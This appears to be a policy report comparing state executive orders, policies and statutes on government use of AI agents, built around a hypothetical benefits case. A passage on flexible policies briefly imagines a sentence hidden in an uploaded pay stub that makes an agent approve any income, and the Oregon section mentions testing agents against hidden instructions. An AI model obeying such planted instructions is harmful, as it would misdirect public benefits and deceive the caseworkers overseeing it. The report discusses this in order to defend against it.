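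Executive orders set policy for Utah's executive branch, so agencies must follow this one, but it may be hard to show that an agency has broken it. The release has no deadlines or penalties, and many of the duties are to lead, collaborate, evaluate or investigate. An agency that briefly looked into one automated service could argue that it had complied.

### What already binds agencies in Oregon

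Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* has been in force since June 16, 2026. Its strongest provision bans state employees from using unapproved AI systems for work. Under the policy, the state also holds agencies accountable for what their employees use.

In Oregon, Enterprise Information Services (EIS), the state CIO's office, approves generative and agentic AI tools. The State of Oregon's *Artificial Intelligence*, the program's web page, lists three Microsoft products already approved for widespread use: Copilot Chat, M365 Copilot and Teams Premium. Agencies must apply to use any other generative or agentic tool.

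The same web page also covers agents that arrive through a software update. EIS treats new AI features in an existing product as a change in risk, and agencies need approval before using them. If a vendor added a feature that let the heating program's case software write to applicants, the agency would need EIS's approval to use it, even if it paid nothing extra.

Oregon's rules are unclear on whether employees can use an agent that Microsoft adds to Copilot without a new review. Under the AI Risk Management Framework that the state published with the policy, agencies do not need to file a form for products the state has already approved, such as Copilot, which suggests employees can use the agent. But according to the web page, every new AI feature needs review, which suggests they can't. Oregon's separate Copilot policy would be the natural place to settle this.

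Oregon Enterprise Information Services' (EIS) *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Procedure* (2026) sets out how an agency gets a proposed AI use approved. The agency first reviews the proposed use internally. It then works through the risk framework, completes an AI Use Form and submits the form with its IT investment request. EIS reviews the submission and may add requirements.

The agency has to describe on the form the risks, how it will test the system before launch, how it will keep auditing the results, and what would make it test again. The heating program should answer all of these. But the form sets no minimum standard for the answers. One agency might promise to have experienced caseworkers decide 200 files again every month, while another might write only that staff will carry out spot checks. The policy doesn't specify whether spot checks are enough, so a reviewer at EIS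 has to decide.

Oregon requires the CIO to approve any AI that evaluates eligibility. This rule is clearer than Utah's reference to rights because applying it doesn't require deciding whether an applicant was entitled to a grant.

The framework also bans any use of the state's most sensitive class of data. The strength of its ban on decisions without appropriate human review depends on the standard for that review, which the State of Oregon published separately. Under that standard, agencies must document what people will review, who may review it and who gives final approval. They must log the reviews only "if deemed appropriate".

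For many uses, Oregon accepts an ordinary approval, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, as proof of human review. This saves employees from keeping duplicate records, but a closed ticket is not evidence of human review if an agent can also close tickets. The more detailed review plans for higher-risk uses may prevent this problem in benefits programs, but it could still arise at an internal help desk.

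### What Oregon has still to write

Much of Oregon's policy is written in the future tense. Under it, EIS will provide training, publish an annual report and specify standards, and the CIO will set up an advisory committee and oversee a statewide registry of AI systems. Agencies will create AI adoption plans, but neither the policy nor the procedure gives a date for them.

EIS published several of the promised documents on the day the policy took effect, including the risk framework and the standard for human review. The policy calls for standards on seven subjects, but the procedure's checklist for agencies covers only six, omitting baseline testing and monitoring. Testing comes up only in the form's questions, so an agency must have a testing plan but has no common standard to measure it against.

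The specifications for AI that affects rights or safety are also "still in development", according to the State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026). They "will likely include" the documents that the heating program would need most: a detailed list of risks, a testing plan with a pass mark that a system must meet before launch, and a monitoring plan that sets out when to withdraw the system.

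Agencies still need the CIO's approval for each higher-risk use, and the CIO can refuse until the standards exist. Under the heading "Crawl, before you walk or run", EIS describes the framework as a first version for agencies with low-risk uses. The main danger is that the CIO approves an urgent project using improvised standards, and the next agency then asks for the same treatment.

Oregon has made more progress on public disclosure. For any public-facing AI, the agency must write a two- or three-page disclosure in plain language for EIS to approve and post online. It must cover the data, the model version, the points where people are involved, the test results, and how to appeal or correct an error. It must also list notable changes to the system, with dates, which matters for agents because a new model can behave differently under the same product name.

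The cook could learn from that document how the agent works in general, but not which income it had recorded for her.

The applicant won't learn this from the short notices that accompany AI output either. The State of Oregon's *User disclosure* (2026) suggests a warning for agents that process documents: "AI can make mistakes. Please double-check all output." That is sensible advice for a caseworker, who can open the pay stub, but an applicant can't check a figure she has never seen. Oregon is still developing the disclosure rules for higher-risk uses, including a way for people to reach a human in some cases.

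Another unfinished rule may conflict with how agents work. Oregon's draft requirements for level 3, or "restricted", data would let a model retrieve such data during a session but not store it afterward. The heating program's wage records would probably count as level 3. The rule is reasonable privacy protection for a chatbot, but an agent that handles an application over several weeks needs to keep what it found in earlier sessions.

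The agency could keep the agent's notes in its own case system and have the agent reread them each time. That seems consistent with the rule, since the model itself would store nothing. But the notes would then be part of the cook's file. If the agent wrongly recorded "income $3,400" on Monday, it would treat that figure as fact on Friday unless it also rechecked the pay stub. Oregon's requirements cover where data may go in some detail. A rule about rechecking earlier findings would be a useful addition.

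The framework mentions agents in one technical passage, which covers keeping their permissions narrow and testing whether someone can trick them with hidden instructions. It lists these measures as "potential" safeguards, and agencies may choose which to use. So Oregon defines agents and requires approval for them, but most of its agent-specific measures are optional.

### Virginia's mandatory approval process

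Virginia acted earlier, in 2024, when Governor Glenn Youngkin signed Executive Order 30. The order directs the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) to publish two sets of AI standards and directs executive agencies to follow them. The policy standards cover the ethical use of AI, the business case for it, the protection of residents' data, and what the Virginia Governor's Office calls "a mandatory approval process for all AI capabilities". The technology standards also apply to suppliers.

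The directives that create these standards do not mention agents, but they are broad enough to include them. The technology standards apply to new and existing uses, to AI embedded in other software, and to systems built by agencies or contractors. Virginia's order is more explicit about tools that agencies already had than Oregon's procedure, which is written for "proposed new uses".

The word "capabilities" is also helpful, perhaps unintentionally. A state that approves a product may never review it again. If Virginia reads its order literally and approves capabilities, an agency that bought a tool to summarize applications would need new approval before the tool could start sorting them into different queues.

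The order fits agents less well where it requires disclaimers on any products or outcomes that AI generates. An agency can print a disclaimer on a letter, but attaching one to a changed record or an application moved to the back of a queue is much harder. "Outcomes" might include such actions, but an agency would have to decide where to put the disclaimer and who should read it.

Because the order leaves the details to VITA, the agency could write separate rules for AI agents by revising its standards, without a new order from the governor. State police and other law enforcement agencies are a partial exception, because the order directs the Secretary of Public Safety and Homeland Security to write their AI standards with the attorney general's office.

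Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, has focused on the risks that AI companies create for Virginians. Her *Executive Order 22 (2026)* (Virginia Governor's Office, 2026) creates an AI task force and a policy planning unit to respond to those risks, and it sets standards for data centers. *Governors take major actions on AI* (Teale, 2026) reported it alongside an order on AI oversight from California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The Virginia task force may well produce ideas that agencies can use, but it is not assigned to check the agencies' own agents.

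The table compares the three states. In Utah's entries, "none reported" means that the governor's press release, as KSL reported it, contained no such provision. Virginia's entries describe the order's directives on AI standards, not the standards themselves.

| | Utah, order of October 2026 | Oregon, policy of June 2026 | Virginia, order of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | State agencies | Most executive agencies, but not the Secretary of State or Treasurer | Executive agencies and their AI suppliers |
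| Definition of an agent | None reported, though it mentions "rogue AI agents" | Yes, based on goals, actions and adaptation | None; covers "all AI capabilities" |
| Human role | Review of determinations affecting individual rights | Review of outputs; no decisions without appropriate review | Left to VITA |
| Deadline | None reported | In force now, but no date for agency plans or unfinished standards | None |
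| Consequence of breach | None reported | No penalty named; EIS can recommend limits on unapproved use | None |

All three are weakest in the last row. An employee who breaks a state policy can presumably face ordinary discipline, and a CIO can cut off access to a tool. But if the heating program launched an unapproved agent that wrongly refused 30 families, nothing in these provisions would require the program to reopen those cases.

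### Flexible policies and fixed rules

The usual argument for governing AI by policy is that policy can change quickly. Amy Koo, who helped coordinate the Georgia project, told StateScoop that AI moves much faster than government and that many things get left behind during the standard process. A CIO can respond to a new problem in days. If applicants discovered that a sentence hidden in an uploaded pay stub could make an agent approve any income, the CIO could order agencies to switch off uploads that afternoon. A legislature might not meet for months, and a statute that listed the approved safeguards could keep agencies using outdated ones.

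Oregon's experience partly supports this. Comments on the draft policy package closed on May 18, according to a newsletter from Oregon Enterprise Information Services (2026), and the policy took effect 29 days later. But the work began much earlier. Governor Tina Kotek created an advisory council at the end of 2023, and it held nine full meetings and 18 subcommittee meetings before approving its plan, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Announces Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. The council approved the plan in February 2025, and the policy followed 16 months later. Revising a policy may be quick, but Oregon took about two and a half years to produce its first full one, which is no faster than many legislatures.

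The main objection to flexible policies is that officials can loosen them as easily as tighten them, sometimes without changing the published wording. An agency might interpret "appropriate human review" in October to mean that a caseworker reads every denial, and by January, facing a backlog of applications, interpret it to mean that she reads one in twenty.

Somebody also has to keep a flexible policy current. The Aspen fellows recommend reviewing policies at least twice a year, as well as after new laws, court decisions, incidents or changes in vendors' technology. Vendors change their agent technology constantly, so an office with one or two people could easily fall behind. In NASCIO's survey of AI officers, 75 percent named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges, and 56 percent said their state had no dedicated AI budget.

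The fellows address this with COMPASS, a tool that uses AI to compare a state's policies with those of other states and with guidance from organizations such as NIST. This could save a small office a lot of reading. COMPASS proposed 36 updates for Georgia, and 12 went forward for staff review. Each recommendation must cite a source that employees can check, and employees make the final decision.

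Knowing what was wrong with the other 24 would help in judging the tool. If most were duplicates or could wait, the tool did well, but if most were mistakes, it created work for the people it was meant to help. Comparing policies can reveal a protection that Oregon has and Georgia lacks, but it is unlikely to reveal one that every state has overlooked, such as a rule for agents that open reviews without being asked.

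Speed is a good reason to let the CIO, rather than the legislature, set technical standards such as how an agent connects to a database. It is a much weaker reason to let the CIO set basic protections. For example, a rule that a person must read every denial before it goes out, with the applicant's documents open, would have made sense decades ago, and a new model would not make it obsolete. Oregon's ban on decisions without appropriate human review is already close to such a rule, but the state would have to replace "appropriate" with a description of what the reviewer must do.

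## Which duties have legislatures written into law?

Texas, Kentucky, Montana, Maryland and New York all have laws on how government uses AI. None requires a caseworker to read every denial, though Montana's comes close. Such a rule would be safer in a statute than in a policy, because a governor or CIO cannot repeal a statute alone. Texas and Kentucky apply their strictest requirements to systems that make decisions about people or weigh heavily in those decisions, and they exempt systems that only prepare a case for someone else to decide. This exemption is large for AI agents, because much of what agencies want them to do is prepare cases.

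### What a statute adds

The Texas Legislature would have to pass another act to undo *S.B. No. 1964*, which the state House passed 104 to 6 in 2025. In Virginia, by contrast, Governor Abigail Spanberger ended her predecessor's requirement to use AI without the legislature.

A statute can also cover offices that a governor does not control. The Texas law requires local governments, as well as state agencies, to adopt a state code of ethics for AI. The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024* (2024) exempts the attorney general, the comptroller and the treasurer, but gave them until June 1, 2025 to write their own "functionally compatible" policies. A statute can also create powers that a CIO could not grant, such as the Texas attorney general's power to seek a court order against an agency that breaks the AI rules.

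New York removed two duties from its law on automated decisions before they took effect. In December 2024, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, which covered software that state agencies use to "make or assist in making decisions", according to Biometric Update's *New York governor signs legislation addressing AI, consumer data protection*. The act required meaningful human review and an impact assessment, a written study of a system's likely harms and safeguards. These duties were to begin a year later. In February 2025, Hochul signed an amendment that removed both requirements, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*.

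The legislature then brought back impact assessments and a weaker form of human review in a second act, which Hochul signed on December 19, 2025, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025). Two months later, she signed another amendment that repealed them again. The Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, a critical history of the law from a conservative think tank, notes that neither duty ever bound an agency.

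Governor Hochul signed all four versions. New York governors often sign a bill after privately agreeing with legislative leaders on changes that the legislature will pass later, and Hochul has done this with about one bill in seven.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8831*, the 2026 amendment, now bars nearly every public employer in the state from using AI in a way that displaces employees or takes over duties they currently perform. Every revision of the law has kept this protection, which expires on July 1, 2028.

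Even a statute that remains in force depends on a governor willing to carry it out. When Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149, 2025), he warned that if federal law barred states from enforcing AI rules, he would instruct agencies to do what is necessary to protect the state's federal funding.

The table gives the main terms of the five laws.

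| Law | Who must comply | What triggers the main duties | Main duties | Enforcement | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, SB 1964 | State agencies; local governments for some duties | AI intended to make, or be a controlling factor in, a decision on access to a government service | Impact assessment, minimum standards, public notice | Attorney general can seek a court order; agency can void a vendor's contract | In force since September 1, 2025 |
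| Kentucky, SB 4 | State departments, agencies and administrative bodies | AI that is a substantial factor in a decision on services; for some duties, any generative AI | Human review, risk-management program, disclosure, appeal | State technology office reviews systems; no penalty | In force since March 24, 2025 |
| Montana, HB 178 | State and local government | A recommendation or decision that could affect a person's rights, duties or privileges | Human review, some disclosure, banned uses | No enforcement section | Enacted in 2025 |
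| Maryland, 2024 act | Executive agencies and public universities | AI whose output is a basis for a decision or action likely to affect rights or critical resources | Impact assessment; compliance with state AI policies | State technology department; no penalty | Limits on new systems since July 1, 2025 |
| New York, LOADinG Act as amended | State agencies, public universities, local governments | AI that would take over employees' existing work | No displacement of employees or transfer of their duties; list of AI hiring tools | Unions, through grievances and the state labor board | Expires July 1, 2028 |

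### How the triggers work

Texas uses three definitions to specify which AI systems trigger its duties. A "consequential decision" is one that significantly affects whether a person gets a government service, or on what conditions. A "controlling factor" is anything that is the main basis for such a decision or is "capable of altering the outcome". A "heightened scrutiny" system is one specifically intended to make these decisions itself or to be a controlling factor in them.

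The definition excludes any system intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment. Without these exclusions, it would cover most agents in a benefits office.

The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to protection of information and declaring an emergency* has nearly the same exclusions. Both lists follow the European Union's AI Act of 2024 almost word for word. But Texas and Kentucky did not copy the EU law's rule that the exclusions never apply to a system that profiles people, which can include evaluating their finances.

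The Texas and Kentucky laws differ on whether coverage depends on a system's intended use. A Texas caseworker who pastes an application into a general-purpose assistant and follows its advice is probably not using a heightened scrutiny system, because nobody designed the assistant for that purpose. Kentucky also covers any system that is in fact a "substantial factor" in the decision, whatever its maker intended. Its law does not define "substantial", so agencies will have to decide what the word means.

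Under the Montana Legislature's *Required review* (2025), a person in an "appropriate responsible position" must review any AI recommendation or decision that could affect someone's rights, duties or privileges, and must be able to reject or change it. The requirement does not exclude preparatory work.

Maryland's definition is the best suited to agents because it covers AI whose output serves as a basis for a "decision or action" that is significantly likely to affect, among other things, access to critical resources. Most definitions written before agents became common mention only decisions. Maryland's wording can also cover harm caused by an agent's action, such as sending an applicant's letter to the wrong address.

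### Three small tools and one lost application

Suppose the heating program buys three tools from the same vendor. The first collects documents and fills in the income on each form. The second sorts the files, putting the applicants who look least likely to qualify last. The third closes a file when it classifies the applicant as unresponsive based on the correspondence. A caseworker decides the remaining cases.

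The first tool records the cook's income as $3,400 and requests another pay stub. The second moves her file to the back of the queue. She mails the pay stub under her married name, nobody matches it to her file, and the third tool closes her application before a caseworker sees it. The cook gets nothing, although no person or tool decided that she was ineligible.

| Duty | Collecting documents | Ordering the queue | Closing stale files |
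|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, impact assessment | No | Probably not | Disputed |
| Texas, public notice | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Kentucky, duties for high-risk AI | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Kentucky, disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Montana, human review | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Maryland, impact assessment | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| New York, ban on transferring work | If employees do it now | If employees do it now | If employees do it now |

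Texas and Kentucky exempt the tool that made the original mistake, because collecting documents is a clear example of a preparatory task. Montana's law covers recommendations and decisions, and an income figure on a form is probably neither. Maryland's law covers the figure because a caseworker will use it as a basis for a decision.

When a program's money is limited, the order of the queue can determine who gets help. If the heating money runs out in February, applicants at the back of the queue in January get nothing. A Texas agency could still call the tool that orders the queue procedural, because the statute doesn't define a "narrow procedural task" and the exclusion depends on what the tool is intended to do.

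Closing files is the hardest case. The agency would describe it as routine administrative work, but it ended the cook's access to the program, which Texas defines as a consequential decision. A court could reasonably treat the closure as a denial, but an agency's lawyer could also reasonably advise that the exclusion applies. The agency would then skip the impact assessment until a court ruled otherwise.

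The Texas law, like Oregon's policy, would not cover a simple timer that closed every file after ten days without a response, because the timer would not infer anything.

The weakness in the Texas and Kentucky triggers is that they apply to each system separately. A single agent that handled applications from start to finish would be much harder to call preparatory. If the vendor splits that agent into three tools, each has a better claim to an exclusion, even though together they do the same work.

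Both states have some broader duties that also cover the smaller tools. The Texas notice requirement applies to any AI system that is public-facing or is a controlling factor in a consequential decision. The exclusions for preparatory and procedural tasks don't apply to this requirement because it doesn't depend on the "heightened scrutiny" label. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Duties of Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee*, which contains most of that state's duties, requires a "clear and conspicuous disclaimer" when AI is used in any process to inform a decision.

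Kentucky also requires policies on human review for all outcomes from generative AI, as well as from high-risk systems, with the amount of review depending on the use and its risk. A tool that writes to the cook about her pay stub should count as generative because it produces text, even though its task is preparatory.

New York's law would probably make it illegal to give an agent the job of collecting documents if caseworkers do that job now. This applies only if the agent meets the state's definition of AI, which covers systems whose predictions, recommendations or decisions directly affect the public. The ban would incidentally protect the cook, because a person would still read her pay stub. But it covers only duties that employees already perform. If no caseworker has ever checked wage records in spring, an agent could start doing so and reopen her case. An earlier version barred agencies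 from giving AI "future duties" that employees would ordinarily perform, but the legislature removed that clause before it took effect.

### The argument over narrow triggers

Legislatures keep the trigger narrow mainly to limit the burden on agencies. According to the Manhattan Institute, the New York sponsor's memorandum for the first amendment described some of the original requirements as unnecessarily burdensome. An impact assessment takes staff time, and few people would want one for a tool that straightens scanned pages. The Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Bledsoe's bill establishing AI framework for state government* describes that state's law as a "risk-based framework", which in practice means reserving the strictest duties for the most dangerous uses.

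Broad wording also worries legislators. Murphy (2025), in *Conversations begin on government use of AI at Montana Legislature*, reported that critics attacked HB 178 as too broad at its first hearing, when it would have required disclosure of AI in anything the government published. The enacted version, quoted in the Montana Department of Labor & Industry's *AI Legislative Update*, requires disclosure only for material that no responsible person has reviewed. But the legislature kept the broad trigger for human review.

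The Manhattan Institute makes the strongest case against broad wording, though it is criticizing New York's ban on transferring work. The law doesn't define terms like "displacement", and no court has interpreted them. A manager who guesses wrong faces a labor complaint, while the benefits of a good system are spread across the public, so the manager will avoid AI for anything close to casework. The institute argues that this gives up the biggest gains, because intake, sorting and drafting are the routine tasks that AI does best.

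That is a good argument against banning agents from routine work, but it is less convincing against reviewing what they do, because review often takes little time. In the earlier example, an agent saved about 167 hours on 1,000 applications. If a caseworker spent three minutes per file comparing the agent's income figure with the pay stub, the review would take 50 hours and the program would still save about 117. She would also have a good chance of finding the cook's vacation payout.

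Supporters of wide coverage point to how agencies already use AI. NYSUT (2025), a New York teachers' union, supported the second LOADinG act, arguing that governments use AI to determine eligibility and process records, often without oversight or the public's knowledge. It wanted to prevent AI from becoming the "sole decision maker" for vital services. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but its point about records is sound, as the cook's misread pay stub shows.

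The Texas law's sponsor seems to have shared some of this worry. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the sponsor's statement of intent listed tools that "optimize internal processes" among the uses of AI that existing law did not adequately address. But the heaviest duties in the final law don't cover many of those tools.

Legislators could avoid much of this dispute by setting different triggers for different duties, as Texas already does with its public notice. Recording what the agent did and having a person check key facts take little enough work to require whenever a mistake could change what someone receives. Legislators could still limit full impact assessments to systems with more power.

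### What agencies have to do

A Texas agency that uses a heightened scrutiny system, or the vendor that supplies it, must assess the system's limitations, its handling of information and its risk of "unlawful harm". Unlawful harm means harm to a member of a legally protected group in violation of law. If a system misread vacation payouts for everyone, the errors would not meet this definition, although the assessment should cover accuracy under limitations. The assessment is confidential, so a person affected by the errors could not read it, even if it had described the problem in advance.

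The minimum standards in the same law are more useful. They must require agencies to document a system's security risks and performance before launch, and again after any material change to the system, its data or its intended use. Repeating the documentation suits agents well, since a vendor can replace the underlying model at any time.

Maryland requires regular impact assessments for high-risk AI and gives agencies until 2027 to assess their older systems. Unusually, it also requires the state's technology department to have policies for notifying people when it learns that a high-risk system may have harmed them, and for telling them how to opt out. Such a notice would help the 30 families whom the heating agent wrongly refused, though the law doesn't require the program to reopen their cases.

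Montana has the strongest human review requirement, but its statute does not specify when the review must happen. An agency could let its AI agent close a file on Monday, have someone review the closure on Friday, and argue that it had complied because the reviewer could still reverse it. Adding the words "before it takes effect" to the statute would rule out this delay.

Kentucky gives applicants the most information. When an AI system makes a decision about a citizen, the agency must disclose how it used AI and how far people were involved, and must offer a way to appeal. An agency might argue that these duties don't apply because its agent only advised and a caseworker made the decision. That argument could succeed because the appeal clause, which covers any consequential decision that "involves" AI, sits under a heading about decisions that AI "makes".

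In Texas, the right to challenge a decision comes from the code of ethics, not the statute itself. According to the University of Texas at El Paso's page *TAC219 General Information*, agencies must provide a way to contest harmful AI decisions, with a designated contact and an internal review. The code also requires that people be able to disable a harmful system. Educate Texas' *Texas K-12 AI Compliance Guide* (2026), which addresses school districts, calls this requirement a "kill-switch mandate".

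Montana and Texas ban some uses of AI outright. The Montana Legislature's *Prohibited use of artificial intelligence by government entity* (2025) bans manipulating people's behavior and classifying them in ways that cause unlawful discrimination or a disparate impact. Texas's HB 149 forbids government social scoring, among other uses. Most of these bans would not apply to an honest mistake about a pay stub. Montana's disparate impact provision might apply if the agent's errors fell mostly on one group, because it depends on the result, not on intent.

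### Enforcement and early signs of compliance

Under Kentucky's AI statute, the Commonwealth Office of Technology, the state's central IT office, writes the standards, runs the approval process and reports to the legislature every year. Byte Back's *Kentucky Enacts Far-Reaching Bill on State Use of AI* calls the statute perhaps the strongest in the nation on a state's own use of AI. That is plausible for its duties but not for its enforcement, because the statute, like Maryland's and Montana's, sets no penalty for an agency that ignores it.

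Texas has more enforcement tools, most of them aimed at vendors. After the attorney general notifies a vendor of a violation, the vendor has 30 days to fix it. If it doesn't, the agency gives notice that it intends to void the contract, which starts another 30 days. If the vendor still hasn't fixed the problem, the agency may void the contract, and a vendor that loses more than one contract this way can be barred from state work. The heating program could keep using a faulty agent throughout those 60 days unless the attorney general went to court.

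When an agency commits a violation, the attorney general can only seek a court order to stop it. The attorney general's office also normally defends Texas agencies when others sue them, so it may be reluctant to enforce the law against them.

The cook could file a complaint on the attorney general's website, which accepts reports of AI unlawfully harming a person's "financial livelihood". She may also ask the Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR) for an explanation, but the law sets no deadline for an answer. The attorney general had to send the legislature a first summary of complaints by November 30, 2026.

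GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work* reported in May 2026 that DIR's board had adopted the code and the minimum standards in February, and that every state agency had completed a review that included questions about AI. The statute doesn't mention AI agents, but David Escamilla, a DIR official, told the board that the code covers agentic AI. Agencies were supposed to adopt their own ethics policies by August.

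DIR has also published a template for the public notice, called AI System Facts. Agencies don't have to send completed notices back for review, so the department won't easily know which agencies never posted one. Searching agency websites would identify many of them at little expense.

New York's ban on transferring work doesn't need a state office to enforce it, because unions have the money and motive to do so. The Manhattan Institute found no formal disputes under the law so far, though such complaints often stay private until they are decided. But in September 2025, before the ban applied to counties, a union had already filed a labor charge against the Nassau County District Attorney's Office for using automated systems to enter case information. The charge was based on collective bargaining law and concerned lost overtime.

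## Do inventories and risk categories catch AI agents?

A union, an auditor or an applicant can challenge an AI agent only after learning that it exists. The easiest way to learn this is often an AI inventory, or registry, which lists and describes the AI systems that agencies use or develop. Oregon has released a draft inventory, and California has published two rounds of its own. Either inventory could reveal an agent, but mostly by luck, because officials organized them around products and scores rather than what a system has permission to do.

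### How an inventory works

An inventory usually starts with a form, such as the AI Use Form that Oregon agencies send to Enterprise Information Services (EIS), the state CIO's office. Under Oregon's AI policy, the planned registry will cover "all AI-using applications in use or development" in state agencies. The public will get an annual report on the whole registry but detailed disclosures for only the riskier applications.

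In July 2026, a month after the policy took effect, the State of Oregon's AI web page linked to the policy and its forms, but not to a registry, an annual report or a disclosure. The policy doesn't specify what the registry will record beyond "details on their uses". In the April draft of the rules, Oregon Enterprise Information Services' *Responsible Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, the registry was to be the "single source of truth" for monitoring and risk as well as for counting applications, but the final policy omits that phrase.

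Oregon had already tried a simpler list. The state's *AI/GenAI Product and Use Case Inventory* (2025), a preliminary draft from the Legislative Fiscal Office, covers 19 agencies. It gives each product's vendor and description, and records whether the product supports decisions, whether anyone has assessed its risks, and whether it is in production.

Agencies answered the first question inconsistently. The Department of Administrative Services, which includes EIS, listed Microsoft's Teams Premium twice, once as supporting decisions and once as not. The Department of Environmental Quality answered yes for Duolingo, a language-learning app. The Department of Revenue answered no for software it was considering that would route tax forms, flag some for follow-up and help prevent fraud. The last answer is the most worrying because an agent could delay a cook's heating money by routing or flagging,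 without making a formal decision.

At least one entry mentions agents. The Department of Early Learning and Care listed JotForm, a tool for building online forms, and noted that its "AI agents" support automated tasks and customer service. The tool was in production without a risk assessment, and the department said the tool didn't support decisions. The entry doesn't make clear whether employees were using the agents or someone had just copied the vendor's list of features.

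The draft was still useful because it included information a CIO needs to control agents. The Department of Environmental Quality estimated that more than 300 of its users were using the free version of ChatGPT without a risk assessment. The Higher Education Coordinating Commission reported that EIS had not explicitly approved the AI that came with the commission's Adobe software.

### What the 84 percent figure leaves out

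In NASCIO's 2025 survey, 84 percent of CIOs said their states were inventorying and documenting uses of generative AI. If all 51 participating states and territories answered the question, that would be 43 of them.

A state could answer yes whether it had a complete public registry or a spreadsheet covering a few departments. Oregon could have answered yes that summer based on its 19-agency draft. The published results don't show how complete the inventories were, whether the public could read them, or whether they separated risky uses from harmless ones. The question also covered generative AI, so a state could have counted every chatbot without knowing which ones could change a record.

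Only 41 percent of the CIOs in the same survey said they had implemented "transparency and accountability" for generative AI. The survey doesn't define the phrase, but the gap suggests that many of the lists were for internal use.

### California's inventory went from zero systems to six

California shows how much an inventory can depend on the people filling in the form. A 2023 law requires the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that agencies use, develop, buy or propose. The law defines an automated decision system as a computational process that issues "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, to assist or replace a person's discretionary decision. The system is high-risk if that decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on someone's access to housing, education, employment, credit or health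 care.

For the first round, the California Department of Technology emailed 204 agencies and sent weekly reminders. According to its report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 replied (the report also gives 197), and none reported a high-risk system.

CalMatters (2025), a news organization that covers California government, pointed to two systems that seemed to contradict this. The corrections department uses a program called COMPAS to score the needs and risks of people in prison. The Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, had used Thomson Reuters software to score claims for fraud. After using those scores, EDD paused benefits for 1.1 million people over the 2020 holidays. About 600,000 of the claims later turned out to be legitimate.

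Deirdre Mulligan, a law and technology scholar at UC Berkeley who had worked on AI policy for the Biden administration, found the result surprising because the law mentions scores and state agencies use many tools that produce them. Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group TechEquity argued that the state needed a broader definition if its current one left out EDD's algorithm. The current definition arguably covered the algorithm, since a fraud score is a simplified output and losing unemployment benefits is a significant effect.

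CalMatters also reported that legislative staff had estimated that assessing similar systems under another bill would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A source asked how that could be true if the state had none. The estimates are weaker evidence than the two named systems because they may have included systems that agencies planned to adopt later.

The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, replied that his department knew only what agencies reported. Even when an agency had a contract for a system, he said, "we don't know how or if they're using it". The EDD and the corrections agency were responsible for deciding whether their algorithms qualified. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* likewise states that an agency that needs help interpreting the law should ask its own lawyers.

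The second round came out in June 2026, more than five months after the law's annual deadline of January 1. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use. Three, including COMPAS, belong to the corrections department. The California State University uses one system to detect cheating in remote exams and another to detect AI-written assignments. The sixth is EDD's fraud software. The inventory also includes a tool in development that checks whether cannabis packaging might appeal to children, and an abandoned trial of a chatbot for screening job applicants.

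The corrections department had already used one of these systems, COMPAS, for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). KPBS reported that the technology department attributed the higher count to more thorough checking, including meetings with agencies.

The checks were a real improvement, but they couldn't find systems that agencies had never mentioned. The department says it interviewed agencies that had reported a high-risk system, to confirm that it qualified. Six agencies then withdrew seven systems. The department did let agencies report late, and both systems that CalMatters had named appeared in the second round, so bad publicity may have helped as much as the interviews did.

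### What readers can learn from California's list

For each system, California publishes who it affects, what decision it informs, its benefits, the alternatives, the types of data and the steps the agency takes to reduce risk. Some of this is useful enough that a lawyer for someone in prison could act on it the same day. For example, the corrections department uses the California Static Risk Assessment to predict from age, gender and criminal history whether someone will be arrested for a felony after release. The department bars anyone with the top score of 5 from its community reentry programs. It can't change an automated score, so a person who thinks the score is wrong must appeal to the county that reported the criminal history.

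The entry for EDD's fraud software is less helpful. EDD tracks false positives, a person reviews all the software's output, and a claimant can appeal a denial to an administrative law judge. But the entry omits the false-positive rate, the figure most readers would want after 2020. The cannabis regulator tested its tool on hundreds of images and found results "very comparable" to its inspectors', but it likewise doesn't say how many results differed.

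The list also leaves out AI that is closer to an agent. KPBS noted that it omits Poppy, an assistant for state employees that can draft documents, research policy and build custom AI tools. Staff from 67 departments gave input during Poppy's pilot, and the state planned to begin a statewide rollout in July 2026. Leaving Poppy out may be correct under the law, since agencies have no particular decision to report for a general assistant. But an employee could use Poppy to build a tool that sorts applications, and that tool might belong on the list.

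The law exempts the courts and the University of California, according to Stocktonia (2026), even though courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun testing an AI tool that drafts orders and writes research memos. CalMatters is compiling its own inventory of state and local systems.

California also has a separate, non-public inventory of high-risk uses of generative AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom ordered in 2023. When CalMatters requested it, the technology department refused, and the state's chief information security officer said releasing it would be an unnecessary security risk.

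### Three definitions of high-risk use

Each state's definition of high-risk use determines which systems receive extra attention. The table compares California and Oregon with Texas, whose statute uses the term "heightened scrutiny". The last two rows return to the heating program, where one tool wrongly filled in the cook's income as $3,400 and another closed her file when nobody matched her reply to it.

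| | California | Oregon | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a use high-risk | A score, classification or similar output that assists or replaces a discretionary decision with a significant effect | Any one of: a public audience, restricted data, an effect on rights or safety, or certain techniques such as emotion recognition | The maker or agency intends the system to make, or be a controlling factor in, a decision on access to a government service |
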